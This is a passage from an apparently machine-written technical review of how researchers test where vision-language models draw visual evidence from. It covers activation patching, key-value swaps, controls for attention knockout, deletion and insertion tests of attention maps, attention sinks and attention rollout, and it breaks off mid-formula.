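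Editing attention changes the information a token receives from other tokens, but not what those tokens contain. Activation patching changes those tokens' contents by copying hidden states from one run of the model into another. The two runs use the same question, but different images with different correct answers.

Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, create many of their pairs by flipping a photograph horizontally, so that "left" becomes "right". Call the original input x, the flipped input x̃ and the answer to the flipped input ỹ. They run the model on x, replace the hidden states of all the image tokens at one layer with those from the run on x̃, and let the run continue. In separate runs they do the same for the question tokens and for the last token. The result is a restoration score:

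(P(ỹ | patched) − P(ỹ | x)) / (P(ỹ | x̃) − P(ỹ | x))

Suppose the model gives "right" a probability of 0.05 for the original photograph and 0.95 for the flipped one. If patching raises it from 0.05 to 0.77, the score is 0.72/0.90 = 0.8. A score of 0 means the patch did not change the probability of ỹ, and a score of 1 means it raised that probability as much as changing the whole image would have.

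Repeating the patch at every layer shows where the information is. Before the first layer, the text tokens are identical in the two runs, so patching the image tokens is equivalent to changing the image. If patching them at a later layer has no effect, the rest of the run no longer uses that information from the image tokens.

Salazar and colleagues keep only pairs for which the model answers both versions correctly. Each pair therefore has two definite answers to move between, but the results don't cover cases the model gets wrong. Because the score is limited to between 0 and 1, a patch that pushed the answer *away* from ỹ would also score 0.

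A group of tokens can score low even if it contains the information. If a researcher patches the question tokens but not the image tokens, the two groups support different answers, and the model may answer from the image. Salazar and colleagues therefore use a second version in which the image is random noise and the question tokens come from a run on the real photograph. This tests whether the question tokens are sufficient when no image competes with them, but not whether the model relies on them when the real image is present.

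Some researchers patch in the opposite direction to try to repair a run that has gone wrong. Wang and colleagues edit one object, attribute or relationship in the image so that the model gives a wrong answer, then restore hidden states from the original run and measure how far the correct answer's logit recovers. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* uses a second image that lacks the object and patches from a single attention head, which links the effect to that head without removing anything.

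### Swapping the image's keys and values

While a VLM writes an answer, it stores the keys and values of earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to recompute them for every new word. It gets information about the image from these stored vectors as it generates each word. Osaka and colleagues replace the image's keys and values in every layer with those from another image, and leave those of the question and the words already written unchanged.

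Their images contained colored shapes, and the question was how many shapes of a certain color were in one quadrant. In the donor image, they recolored shapes in that quadrant so that the correct count was different. They measured how often the model gave the donor's count after the swap, and subtracted how often it gave that count without a swap, since it sometimes does so by mistake.

The swap changes what the model takes from the image now, but not what it took earlier. Activation patching at an early layer also changes the question tokens, because they attend to the patched image in later layers. In the swap, the question tokens keep the information from the original image. If the answer doesn't move towards the donor's, it may already have been determined, or the model may be using the text it has generated.

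A fall in accuracy after a knockout is ambiguous, because the model may have lost information it needed or the edit may have disrupted it in some general way. Researchers therefore need covering, patching and swapping as well as edits to attention. Osaka and colleagues introduced their swap to address this ambiguity. With patching and swapping, researchers can predict which new answer should appear, and covering removes the evidence without interfering with the model's internals.

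### Controls

Nearly any change to a model or an image hurts performance somewhat. *Decompose, Look, and Reason* (2026) covered the regions its model attended to most in questions about small details, and accuracy fell by 47.3 percentage points. Covering the same number of random regions lowered accuracy by 6.1 points, so only the remaining 41.2 points can count as evidence about which regions matter.

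The control should match the edit in size. *R³Sieve* matched both the covered area and the number of image tokens. Zhang and colleagues compared blocking the patches that contain the relevant objects with blocking all the other patches. When the objects are small, the other patches outnumber the object patches, so if blocking them has a bigger effect, their number could be the reason.

A control for a knockout can match either the number of blocked connections or the total attention they carry. Blocking ten random connections matches the number, but if the ten strongest carry 30% of the attention and the random ones carry 1%, blocking the strongest changes the remaining weights far more after renormalization. To show that the content of those ten patches matters, a better control would block other connections that carry about 30% in total. For heads, the control would disable the same number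 at random, preferably in the same layers.

Osaka and colleagues used two controls for their swap. Replacing the image's keys and values with newly computed ones from the same image reproduced the answer word for word in all 59 cases they checked, so the replacement procedure itself did no harm. Swapping in an image with a change outside the relevant quadrant reduced accuracy by only 1.2 points, with a confidence interval that included zero.

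Rerunning an unedited model can change its answers, because small rounding differences may change one word and then the words that follow. In one test by Osaka and colleagues, the same knockout lowered the score by 24 or 28 points, depending on how many questions the software processed at once. They therefore compared edited and unedited runs only under identical settings.

### Inputs unlike any seen in training

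An edit may change a model's answer because it creates conditions that were absent from training, such as a gray rectangle in a photograph, blocked attention to the image, or a head that outputs zero. Bastings and Filippova raised this problem for erased words, and it affects every method in this section to some degree.

Salazar and colleagues asked a model where a shape was in one set of pictures. When they replaced each picture with noise, the model's most likely next word was "now" in all 400 cases. This suggests that the model was no longer answering the question, rather than guessing the wrong position, so the run is a poor stand-in for "the same model without the visual evidence".

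One remedy is to repeat the test with different replacements. Salazar and colleagues also tried solid black and solid white images. When they patched question tokens from the real photograph into these runs, the model recognized 91.7% of the objects in natural images with either color, and 81.9% with noise. The general finding held, but the arbitrary choice of replacement changed the result by about ten points. *AnswerMap* also repeats its deletion test with blur.

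Another remedy is to make the change realistic. Wang and colleagues use image-editing software to turn a red object green, for example, and leave the rest of the photograph unchanged. They cite Zhang and Nanda, who found that strong perturbations can produce inputs unlike the model's training data and give misleading results. Some realistic edits still failed or changed something else, so Wang and colleagues inspected the images by hand and discarded about 10%.

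Edits inside the model can replace hidden states with ones from a real run instead of zeros or random numbers. *Beyond Visual Memory* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of replacement in models that generate vectors instead of words for part of their reasoning. Replacing these vectors with zeros, random vectors or fixed ones changed average accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points. Because such replacements differ from what the model normally processes, Guo and colleagues also inserted vectors from runs on other questions. The model gave the other question's answer in 5.3% to 12.7% of cases, below the 25% expected by chance.

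Using real hidden states doesn't completely remove the problem, because they can still be combined in new ways. After a key-value swap, the text tokens contain information from one image and the image tokens from another, which never happens in an ordinary run. Osaka and colleagues acknowledge that their controls can't exclude every effect of this mixture, and they also list their unfamiliar attention mask as a limitation.

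An edit that ruins the answer may do so only because it gives the model unfamiliar inputs. This is mainly a problem for positive results, since unfamiliarity can't easily explain why an answer stays the same. When the answer doesn't change, redundancy and rerouting are the greater worry.

### How many layers to edit

Blocking attention in a single layer often has little effect, because a token keeps the information it got from the image in earlier layers and can attend to the image again in the next one. *Map the Flow* (Kim, Kim and Han, 2025), a study of models that answer questions about videos, found that information bypassed the knockout when too few layers were blocked. The study settled on blocking nine layers at a time, as Zhang and colleagues did.

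A nine-layer window covers more than a quarter of a 32-layer model. Researchers slide the window through the network and plot each effect at the window's middle layer, so an effect plotted at layer 10 may come from anywhere between layers 6 and 14. Zhang and colleagues tried other window sizes and saw similar trends. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* shows results for single layers next to results for groups of six, so readers can see how much the window size matters.

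Blocking attention in every layer closes the route entirely but doesn't show which layers the model used it in. It is also the most likely to make the model rely on another route. The number of neighboring layers edited together seems to matter less for activation patching. When Salazar and colleagues patched question tokens in three neighboring layers instead of one, the overall pattern stayed the same.

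### Accuracy or probability?

Accuracy changes only when an edit changes the model's answer. In the worked example, knocking out A cut the output from 0.6 to 0.2, but accuracy would not have changed. Zhang and colleagues instead report the relative change in the probability of the original answer, 100 × (p₂ − p₁)/p₁, where p₁ is the probability before the knockout and p₂ the probability after it. A fall from 0.90 to 0.63 is a change of −30%, even though the model still gives the same answer. But relative changes make small differences look large when the starting probability is low, so a fall from 0.02 to 0.01 is a change of −50%.

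A continuous measure is also useful for wrong answers, where accuracy cannot fall further. In the *R³Sieve* experiment, the model answered 15 of the 115 questions incorrectly with nothing covered. On these questions, covering the relevant object reduced the correct option's margin by 1.47 more than covering the control region did, so the object was still affecting the model's scores.

Accuracy can stay the same while many answers change, if as many become right as become wrong. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) reports moving attention from sinks to the rest of the image in two models. Accuracy stayed flat, but agreement with the unedited model ranged from 0.89 to 0.97. Even if no answer changes, the sample may be too small to rule out an effect. Osaka and colleagues show that when no answers change in n independent examples, the 95% confidence interval for the rate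 of changed answers extends up to 1 − 0.025^(1/n), which is 3.6% for 100 examples.

Measuring an edit by the probability of the correct answer can also miss information, as Salazar and colleagues found when they patched question tokens into runs on noise. When the task was to locate a shape, the correct answer ranked highest among the four permitted answers ("top", "bottom", "left" and "right") in every case. Yet the average restoration score was only 0.08, which on its own would suggest that the question tokens contained almost nothing useful. The score was low because the model had put most of its probability on "center", which was not a permitted answer. Even with the intact image, "center" was its first choice in 184 of 400 cases. The two results are consistent because the restoration score measured how likely the model was to say the right word, while accuracy measured whether it could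 tell the four positions apart.

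## If the regions a map highlights are removed, does the answer change?

A deletion test covers the parts of an image that a map ranks highest and reruns the model on the same question. If the map is faithful, this should change more answers than covering random parts of the same size. An insertion test instead starts from a blank image, restores the highest-ranked parts and checks how soon the original answer comes back. Researchers have run both tests on attention maps, and the results depend heavily on the questions and on how the map was made.

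### Graying out an eighth of the picture

*AnswerMap* compares attention with several other kinds of map on Qwen3-VL-4B, an open-weight VLM with four billion parameters. It uses 400 questions from TextVQA, which ask about writing in photographs, and 800 from GQA, which ask about objects and their relations. The results include only questions that the model answered correctly when it saw the original image. The experimenters reduced each map to an 8×8 grid, grayed out the parts of the image under the eight brightest cells (12.5% of the image), and asked the question again. The table shows the percentage of correct answers that changed.

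| Map | TextVQA | GQA |
|---|---|---|
| Band map | 53.4 | 22.4 |
| Occlusion | 48.8 | 18.2 |
| Gradient relevancy | 36.8 | 17.1 |
| Token activation | 33.2 | 8.8 |
| Attention, selected layer | 18.8 | 3.0 |
| Attention, last layer | 18.3 | 4.2 |
| Attention rollout | 9.5 | 3.4 |
| Random cells | 8.2 | 4.5 |

The band map is the paper's own method. Gradient relevancy multiplies attention weights by their gradients and combines the results across layers. Token activation passes each image token's hidden state through the model's output layer and measures the resulting score for a word of the answer.

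On TextVQA, covering the regions attention highlighted changed more than twice as many answers as covering random cells. With about 400 questions, a gap that size is unlikely to be luck. Blurring the cells instead of graying them gave almost the same figures, 19.3% for highlighted cells and 8.7% for random ones. On GQA, covering the highlighted regions changed slightly fewer answers than covering random cells. That difference could easily be luck, so the fair reading is that attention did no better than random. *AnswerMap* concludes that attention fails the test, which is right for GQA but too harsh for TextVQA.

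The comparison with the other maps is worse for attention. Removing the regions that attention ranked highest left over 80% of the TextVQA answers unchanged. On the same questions, removing the same amount of area according to the best of the other maps changed more than half of the answers. Evidence that appears in several places therefore doesn't fully explain attention's result. For many questions, the answer depended on a region that attention ranked below others.

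The band map is computed from the model's answers to the yes/no questions about single bands described earlier, without using the model's internals. Each cell's value is the product of the probabilities of "yes" for its row and its column. If the model gives a row 0.9 and a column 0.8, the cell where they cross gets 0.72. Another cell in that row, in a column with a probability of 0.1, gets 0.09. The method wrongly highlights empty cells when two matching objects are in different rows and columns, because the two other cells where their bands cross also get high values.

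Results were similar on three larger models, where deleting the cells highlighted by the band map changed 45.8% to 51.1% of TextVQA answers, compared with 7.4% to 9.6% for random cells. But the paper reports no deletion results for attention on those models, so its finding about attention rests on Qwen3-VL-4B alone. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models* (Mann, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026) reports that masking the most attended 30% of patches lowered accuracy by 8.2 to 11.3 points in three other VLMs.

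### Was that attention's best map?

The selected layer in the table is layer 15 of 36. *AnswerMap* chose it by asking the model to point to objects in 200 examples and checking which layer's map agreed best with the points. It did not use the deletion test to choose the layer, so another layer might have done better on that test.

Layer 15 looks like a doubtful choice even for studying pointing. On 800 examples that include those 200, the paper measures how often a map rates the cell containing the model's point above a random cell, where 0.5 is chance. Layer 15 scored 0.380 and the last layer 0.464. Layer 15 was clearly ahead only in how well the center of its map followed the point's coordinates (correlation 0.224). On Qwen3-VL-8B, the selected layer's attention scored 0.634, which is another reason not to generalize from the 4B model.

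The table also contains no map from selected heads. The paper reports that a version of Kang and colleagues' method that picks heads separately for each example had deletion results no better than random. The comparison does not include the published method, which picks heads with the help of a calibration set.

Simply averaging attention can produce a poor map. Fu, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Bits, Not Boxes* that averaged attention in Qwen3-VL-8B peaked at the top-left patch for 89% of their questions about COCO photographs. That patch is an attention sink, which draws attention whatever the question is. The researchers remove its influence by comparing two runs on the same image, one with the question and one with a request for a general description.

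Suppose the corner patch gets 40% of a head's attention to the image in both runs, while the patch with the cat goes from 1% to 4% when the question mentions a cat. A patch's score is the base-2 logarithm of the factor by which its attention changes, so the corner gets 0 and the cat gets 2. Fu and colleagues combine these scores over heads and layers, giving more weight to layers where questions shift attention across the image most. Across six models, the brightest patch of this contrastive map fell on the right object in 72% of COCO questions, compared with 22% for averaged attention and 20% for a random patch.

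Fu and colleagues then ran deletion and insertion tests, tracking the probability of the original answer's first token. On COCO, where they asked about the presence and color of objects, the contrastive map came first with an average rank of 1.1. On TextVQA, four maps ranked ahead of it, including plain averaged attention. So a map that is much better at finding the object in the question can be worse at ranking the regions that the answer depends on. They do not determine why. Their result is another reason not to choose a layer by how well its attention points to the object and then judge that attention with a deletion test.

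Combining attention from all heads and layers may suit images that contain text. Hutchinson, Mehdaoui and Madhyastha (2026), in *Attention-Guided Saliency Maps for Interpreting Visualization Literacy in VLMs*, use this method to explain answers about charts, and they report that a deletion test supports the maps' faithfulness. Charts are probably a favorable case, since a chart often shows a given value in only one place. The strength of this support depends on how much more the answer changes when the highlighted regions are covered than when random regions are covered.

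Another way to improve on raw attention is to include the value vectors that the weights multiply. Gong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Saliency-R1*, pass each weighted value vector through the output layer to see how much it adds to the logit of the next word, and keep only the positive contributions. This measures an image token's direct contribution but leaves out anything that reaches the answer through other tokens.

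One study tested the maps on descriptions that Qwen2.5-VL-3B wrote of 1,000 COCO images. It scaled the log-likelihood of the original description so that the intact image scored 100 and a blank one 0. After the top 30% of pixels were removed, the score was 73.5 for raw attention, 58.5 for rollout and 50.3 for the study's own map, where lower is better. In the insertion test, restoring the top 30% recovered 16.0 points for raw attention and 45.2 for the study's map. The published comparison has no random control, so it shows that raw attention was worse than the alternatives but not whether it was better than chance.

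Gradient relevancy also starts from attention weights. In the first table, removing the regions it highlights changed about twice as many TextVQA answers as removing those highlighted by the weights alone, and nearly six times as many GQA answers. Some of that improvement must come from the gradients, but attention evidently contains more information about which regions matter than a raw map shows.

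### Questions that don't need the image

If a model can answer from the question alone, covering the right region of the image doesn't change the answer. *AnswerMap* checked for this by deleting the whole image. Covering the band map's regions changed 57.4% of the TextVQA answers that depended on the image and 22.0% of those that didn't.

Given the overall rate of 53.4%, these figures imply that about 89% of the correct TextVQA answers needed the image. The same arithmetic gives about 66% for GQA questions whose answer is not yes or no. This lower share helps explain why every map did worse on GQA, but it can't explain the attention map's result there. On those GQA questions, covering the regions the attention map highlights changed only 2.2% of answers, while covering random cells changed 5.6% and covering the band map's regions changed 26.2%.

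The 22.0% is strange because these answers stayed the same without the image, yet changed when only an eighth of it was removed. Perhaps the model could guess a brand name without a picture, but chose a different word when it saw the scene with the sign grayed out. Gray squares alone were not the cause, because graying out random cells changed only 2.4% of these answers. A changed answer therefore doesn't always mean the model lost evidence it needed.

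Some answers are also easier to change than others. On POPE, a benchmark that asks whether a named object is in the picture, covering random cells changed 1.4% of the correct "yes" answers and 11.2% of the "yes" answers about objects that weren't there. Covering the band map's regions changed 41.0% and 69.5% of them, respectively. A map can identify which regions a wrong answer depends on, but right and wrong answers need separate controls.

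Ky, Ghamizi and Cordy (2026), in *Measuring Cross-Modal Synergy*, argue that questions like these make ordinary deletion tests unreliable for VLMs. In one example, the question is whether there is a tennis racket. Even with a human-drawn box around the racket as the map, removing the box's contents hardly affects the model's confidence. Insertion tests fail in the opposite way. If the text alone makes the model fully confident before any of the image is restored, a random map gets a perfect score.

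They propose a score that removes image regions and words separately and together. At each step of a deletion, it is

confidence with both removed − confidence with the image regions removed − confidence with the words removed + confidence with nothing removed

If the model needs both the regions and the words, its confidence drops from 1 to 0 when either is missing, and the score is 0 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 1. If the text alone decides the answer, the score is 0 − 1 − 0 + 1 = 0, so the image regions a map highlights neither raise nor lower its score. A version for insertion works similarly, and the final score averages the two versions over many steps.

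The formula gives a misleading score when the image and the text are each enough to answer the question. Confidence then falls only when both are removed, so the score is 0 − 1 − 1 + 1 = −1, and a method that correctly found the evidence in both scores below one that found nothing. Ky and colleagues reduce this risk by choosing datasets whose designers tried to remove questions that text alone can answer.

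They compared eight explanation methods with random scores on LLaVA-1.5-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-3B and InternVL-3.5-2B. Methods built on attention took the top three places.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.102 |
| Attention rollout | 0.101 |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | 0.099 |
| Input × gradient | 0.090 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.089 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.084 |
| LLaVA-CAM | 0.081 |
| Token activation | 0.081 |
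| Random | 0.073 |

LLaVA-CAM and token activation, which were designed for VLMs, barely beat random scores. Ky and colleagues suspect that these methods work like object detectors, so their maps look convincing but don't capture how the model combines the image with the question. AttnLRP and rollout beat random scores by a small margin, about 0.03. The difference was statistically significant after the analysis allowed for differences between models, datasets and questions, but a single method's scores typically varied by 0.10 or more from one question to another.

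This is good evidence that attention is a useful starting point, but none of the three leading methods is a raw attention map. Rollout combines several layers, and AttnLRP covers the whole network, including the parts that aren't attention.

Rollout also did little better than random cells on TextVQA in *AnswerMap*, and no better on GQA. *AnswerMap* and Ky and colleagues used different models and different tests. The score from Ky and colleagues also depends on how well a method ranks the words of the question, so a method might score well with a mediocre ranking of patches. Finding out whether the bright patches matter still requires a test on the image alone, with questions that the model can't answer without the image.

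### When covering the right object changes nothing

A picture can contain several clues to the same answer. Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing without Looking*, covered objects in images where the correct answer to "Is it there?" was always yes. They either blackened the object's exact outline or covered a whole box around it, and recorded how often seven VLMs still answered "yes". These are the results for three of the models on POPE:

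| Model | Original | Object blackened | Box blackened |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 97% | 87% | 71% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 93% | 75% | 44% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 96% | 90% | 74% |

Covering the object lowered LLaVA's "yes" rate by only ten points, so even a map that highlighted exactly the right object would have looked poor in a deletion test. The models did need the image, because accuracy fell to near chance without one. The drop was small partly because blackening an object's exact outline leaves its silhouette, and a black glove-shaped patch on a baseball player's hand is still a good clue. But most of LLaVA's answers also stayed the same when a box covered the object and hid its silhouette.

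Lan and colleagues also used image-editing software to replace the object with something unrelated. In 63% of cases, LLaVA still answered that the original object was there, apparently based on the rest of the scene. Qwen3-VL-4B did so in 27%.

A failed deletion test can therefore mean two things. The model may have used both the object and the scene, in which case the map was right and the scene alone was enough to produce the same answer once the object was removed. Or the model may have used only the scene, in which case a map highlighting the object was wrong. Output probabilities help a little in telling these apart. The models' preference for "yes" over "no" weakened when the object was covered, even where the answer stayed the same, so the object had contributed something.

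Insertion also helps, because a model shown only one region can't rely on evidence from elsewhere in the picture. The band map has the same advantage, whereas occlusion assigns a cell no importance if the rest of the image makes up for its absence.

According to *AnswerMap*, *Visual attention faithfulness in vision-language models is heterogeneous* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that attention's faithfulness varies from input to input and that often no attended region is necessary by itself. If that is right, an average such as 18.8% can mislead, because it might combine some questions where the map is an excellent guide with many others where removing any single region would not change the answer.

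### Chest X-rays

In medicine, the audit by Sadanandan and Behzadan applied three tests to VLMs that answer questions about chest X-rays. The tests measured overlap with boxes that radiologists drew in 637 cases, overlap with radiologists' outlines of findings in 643 cases, and the effect of covering each patch. Most of the work used MedGemma-4B and two fine-tuned versions of it. The attention maps in the box and patch tests came from the last text token.

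In the box test, the radiologist's box scored 0.037 for attention coverage with the original MedGemma, lower than a shifted copy of the box (0.042) or a random box far from it (0.052). The outlines gave a slightly better result. Raw attention placed 4 to 7 percentage points more of its weight inside them than inside shuffled ones, but no method put more than 22% inside the outlines. Both tests measure agreement with a radiologist, so they test plausibility.

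Covering a patch tests whether the model's answer depends on it. For each X-ray, Sadanandan and Behzadan covered each of the 256 patches in turn and recorded how much the model's margin for its answer fell. They then ranked the patches by this drop and by attention, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if they are identical and −1 if they are opposite.

| Model | Correlation | 95% confidence interval |
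|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | −0.098 | −0.121 to −0.075 |
| MedGemma-4B, fine-tuned in five layers | −0.050 | −0.071 to −0.030 |
| MedGemma-4B, fine-tuned in all layers | −0.168 | −0.190 to −0.146 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B (64 patches) | −0.117 | −0.130 to −0.104 |
| LLaVA-RAD | 0.137 | 0.117 to 0.156 |

LLaVA-RAD almost always gives the same answer without the image, so covering patches had very little effect, and its positive correlation is weak evidence that attention identifies the patches that matter. The other correlations are negative but small. On a second dataset, VinDr-CXR, the three MedGemma models had correlations between 0.053 and 0.061. The safest conclusion is that attention was almost unrelated to which patches mattered, rather than reliably lower on those patches.

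Covering one patch at a time is a severe test of any map, because an enlarged heart takes up many patches and hiding one leaves plenty of evidence in its neighbors. Other explanation methods also failed this test. When the comparison used only the size of each patch's effect, not its direction, integrated gradients had a correlation of −0.276 in the original MedGemma, about the same as raw attention's −0.263. RISE, which covers many random combinations of patches, had a correlation of only 0.010. Because RISE also covers parts of the image, one would expect it to agree better with the patch test if that test were a dependable standard. Sadanandan and Behzadan explain that the models hardly responded to random masking, which left RISE's maps almost uniform.

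But the patch test did pick up some signal. In the original MedGemma, 14.8% of the causal effect fell inside the radiologists' boxes, compared with 8.7% of the attention. Qwen3-VL showed the opposite pattern, with 19.8% of the attention inside the boxes but only 3.1% of the causal effect. A radiologist would have found Qwen3-VL's maps more reassuring than MedGemma's, although its answers hardly depended on the marked areas.

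The audit used two image classifiers trained on chest X-rays as positive controls, to show that a good map could pass. Their maps clearly beat shuffled outlines. This supports the overlap test but not the causal one, because the published patch correlations include no classifier. In a separate insertion test, one classifier's map scored 0.690 and a random map scored 0.666. Sadanandan and Behzadan call that gap of 0.024 a real effect, yet they describe gaps of up to 0.024 in the VLMs as uniformly small. So although there is fairly strong evidence that the VLMs' attention maps are poor guides, there is little evidence that the classifiers' maps are causally better.

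Missing a radiologist's box counts against a map only if the box matters to the model. Sadanandan and Behzadan tested whether it does for CheXagent, a VLM specialized in chest X-rays, by covering either the box or a random region of the same size. On PadChest, the dataset that supplied the 637 boxes, covering the box reduced the model's margin by only 0.038 more than covering the random region, with a confidence interval that included zero. On VinDr-CXR, the difference was 0.568. A map that ignored the boxes might therefore have been faithful on PadChest but wrong on VinDr-CXR.

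### Models trained to attend

Training can make the attended regions matter more to the answer. *NAS-PO* (2026) adds a component to reinforcement learning that acts on the model's attention to the image. With this training, removing the 15% of patches with the most attention changed the answer more often than removing the 15% with the least, by 31 percentage points. The difference was 13 points with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, on its own.

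Even the model without the extra component was more sensitive to losing the patches it attended to most than those it attended to least. But the least attended patches may be empty sky or bare wall, which would make this an easier test than a comparison with random patches.

*Decompose, Look, and Reason* takes another approach, adding a separate module called the grounder to find evidence. When the VLM writes a sub-question about the image, the grounder searches the encoder's output for relevant evidence and inserts the result into the model's reasoning as a series of vectors. During training, the system received an extra reward when its answer was correct and the grounder's attention resembled a map from another vision-language model. Because the grounder has its own cross-attention layers, a deletion test of its map would test the grounder and reveal little about the attention weights inside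 an ordinary VLM.

A large effect in a deletion test is strong evidence that the highlighted regions were necessary, but it doesn't establish that attention carried their content to the answer. V*, a benchmark of questions about small details in large scenes, suits such a test unusually well, because covering the one or two small objects that a question concerns removes nearly all the evidence. But even on V*, a separate object detector could pass the test by highlighting the same objects, though it played no part in the answer.

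## Why can a region receive much attention and have little effect?

Covering a region that is bright in the attention map can leave the answer unchanged because other parts of the input supply the same evidence. An attention weight can also be a poor measure of what a patch contributes, which depends on the patch's value vector, its position in the sequence and the information that image tokens have already exchanged.

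### A large weight on a small value

Suppose patch A has an attention weight of 0.7 and patch B has a weight of 0.1. After the head's output matrix converts their value vectors into the format of the hidden state, A's vector has a length of 0.01 and B's has a length of 2. A's contribution then has a length of 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.007, and B's has a length of 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. A is seven times as bright as B on the map, but B adds nearly 29 times as much to the hidden state.

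Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, looked for this pattern in BERT on 992 Wikipedia passages. The token that separates two paragraphs often received a very large weight. But the larger its weight, the shorter its converted value vector tended to be (a rank correlation of −0.69), so it contributed little. For ordinary tokens the correlation was only −0.06. The separator result fits an earlier proposal that a head attends to this token when there is nothing useful to collect.

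Patches A and B are an extreme case. In BERT, the lengths of the converted vectors typically varied by about 22% around a head's average. In the head with the most variation, the longest vector was about 13 times as long as the shortest. Ignoring the values therefore causes a modest error for most tokens and a serious one for a few special tokens.

Kobayashi and colleagues measure each contribution by the length of the weighted vector instead of by the attention weight alone. In a German–English translation model, this matched words to their translations more accurately than the weights did. The method assumes that longer contributions matter more, but contributions of (0.2, 0) and (−0.2, 0) are equally long and cancel out, and a long vector can point in a direction that has little effect on later layers. Gong and colleagues' method avoids part of this problem because it measures how much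 each contribution raises the next word's logit.

### Attention sinks in the image

In *See What You Are Told*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that LLaVA-1.5-7B attends to the same few irrelevant image patches whichever word it is processing, so a patch that is bright for "knife" is also bright for "cup". In the hidden states of these patches, two of the 4,096 entries, numbers 1415 and 2533, are extremely large. The same two entries are extremely large in the token that marks the beginning of the text, which is a well-known attention sink.

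This gave them a way to identify sinks without judging relevance by eye. They take the larger of the two entries, ignoring sign, divide it by the root mean square of all the entries, and count the token as a sink if the result is at least 20. At that threshold, one entry accounts for about 10% of the vector's squared length, compared with 0.02% for an average entry. They chose 20 because it separated the high-attention image tokens into two clear groups in a sample of 100 questions. The large entries appear in layer 2 and persist to the last layer. Other VLMs, including Qwen2-VL-7B, have the same pattern in different entries.

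*What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) reports that the image tokens that become sinks are nearly identical from one picture to the next, with a similarity above 0.95 even before the first layer. Because these tokens hardly change with the picture, they can carry little information about what it shows.

Location is a poor way to recognize a sink. In images from the Pascal VOC dataset, 90.5% of the sinks were in the background, but so were 82.9% of all image tokens.

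Kang and colleagues then used attention knockout to stop the text tokens from attending to the image sinks, and LLaVA's performance on POPE barely changed. The sinks' weighted value vectors were also much shorter than those of other image tokens, so the sinks are a real example of patch A. As the earlier example showed, blocking a sink can do harm because its attention weight shifts to other tokens. Here the beginning-of-text token was still available and probably took up much of that weight.

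Blocking the same number of random image tokens hurt performance far more than blocking the sinks. This result is hard to reconcile with the pruning experiments described below, in which removing a random three quarters of LLaVA's image tokens lowered its POPE score only from 85.9 to 79.4. Kang and colleagues drew new random tokens for every layer, which they acknowledge makes the two conditions less comparable. The finding that the model can work without the sinks' content is therefore more reliable than the contrast with random tokens.

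They also moved 60% of the attention on all sinks, including those in the text, to the non-sink image tokens, in proportion to those tokens' existing weights. They did this in selected heads that attend mainly to non-sink parts of the image. LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on POPE rose from 84.8% to 85.9%. Its score on VizWiz, a set of questions about photographs taken by blind people, rose from 50.0 to 53.7, but its score on VQA v2 rose only from 78.5 to 78.6. They had tuned the settings on samples from some of the same benchmarks. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, described earlier, found no gain in accuracy from a similar edit.

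When Kang and colleagues applied the edit to every head, the model could no longer produce answers and scored zero. So the weight on a sink can matter even if the sink's content doesn't, probably because that weight limits how much the head adds from other tokens. It is reasonable to remove sinks from a map, but the model may not work the same way without them.

### A bias towards the bottom of the picture

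LLaVA's image tokens run row by row from the top left to the bottom right, so the last ones come from the bottom of the picture. Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Debiasing for Token Pruning in Vision–Language Models*, found that attention rises along this sequence. They fitted the average weights with the curve

f(x) = μe^(σx)

where x runs from 0 at the first image token to 1 at the last. The last token's fitted weight is therefore e^σ times the first token's. On questions from VQA v2, σ was 0.91 for the attention used by FastV, a method that deletes image tokens with low attention. The last patch thus got about 2.5 times the weight of the first.

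Keeping only the highest-ranked patches exaggerates the bias. The same curve fitted to how often FastV kept each patch had a σ of 2.56, so FastV kept the last patch about 13 times as often as the first. A figure that highlights only the top 20 patches could exaggerate the bias in the same way.

LLaVA adds blank strips to photographs that aren't square, and these strips can also attract a lot of attention. When Zhao and colleagues filled the strips with a mirror image of the photograph, the attention sinks moved into the background of the scene.

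Their correction divides each weight by the fitted curve's value at that position and sets the weights on padding to zero. It assumes that the rise towards the bottom is unrelated to content. Some of the rise may reflect content, since outdoor photographs often have sky at the top and their subjects lower down, and the correction would remove that difference too. But a model that used the corrected weights to choose which image tokens to keep answered more questions correctly, so the correction probably removes more distortion than information.

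### When a patch contains information from elsewhere

Image tokens also pick up information from one another. Suppose the token for a patch of bare table picks up information about a cup higher in the picture, and the last token then takes information from the table token. The map highlights the table. If someone grays out that patch in the photograph, its token can still pick up information about the cup, and the answer stays the same. The answer depended on the token, but not on the highlighted part of the picture.

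In the language model, the mask lets information pass only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the last image tokens, at the bottom of the picture, can collect information from all of it. This may account for some of the attention they receive.

In *When Token Pruning is Worse than Random*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how the information in individual image tokens changes with depth. At a given layer, they deleted every image token but one, then recorded how much deleting that last token lowered the probability of the correct answer. In the early layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B, the most informative tokens clustered around important objects, such as a baseball player. The differences between tokens shrank from layer 9, and by layer 16 every token had almost no effect.

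At that depth, the researchers could delete all the image tokens with little loss on MME, a broad test of perception and reasoning. On TextVQA, they could do so only from about layer 24. The corresponding layers for Qwen2.5-VL-7B were about 20 and 27. A map from a later layer can still have bright regions, but the answer no longer depends on them.

These results don't show how much of the change comes from mixing, because the differences between image tokens would also disappear if the text tokens had already copied the information they needed.

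### Following information through the layers

*Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020) introduced attention rollout to trace information back through these exchanges. Rollout first averages the attention matrices of all the heads in a layer. It then adds the part of each hidden state that carries over from the layer before. In the version that *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) uses, the adjusted matrix is

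Â = 0.5A + 0.5I

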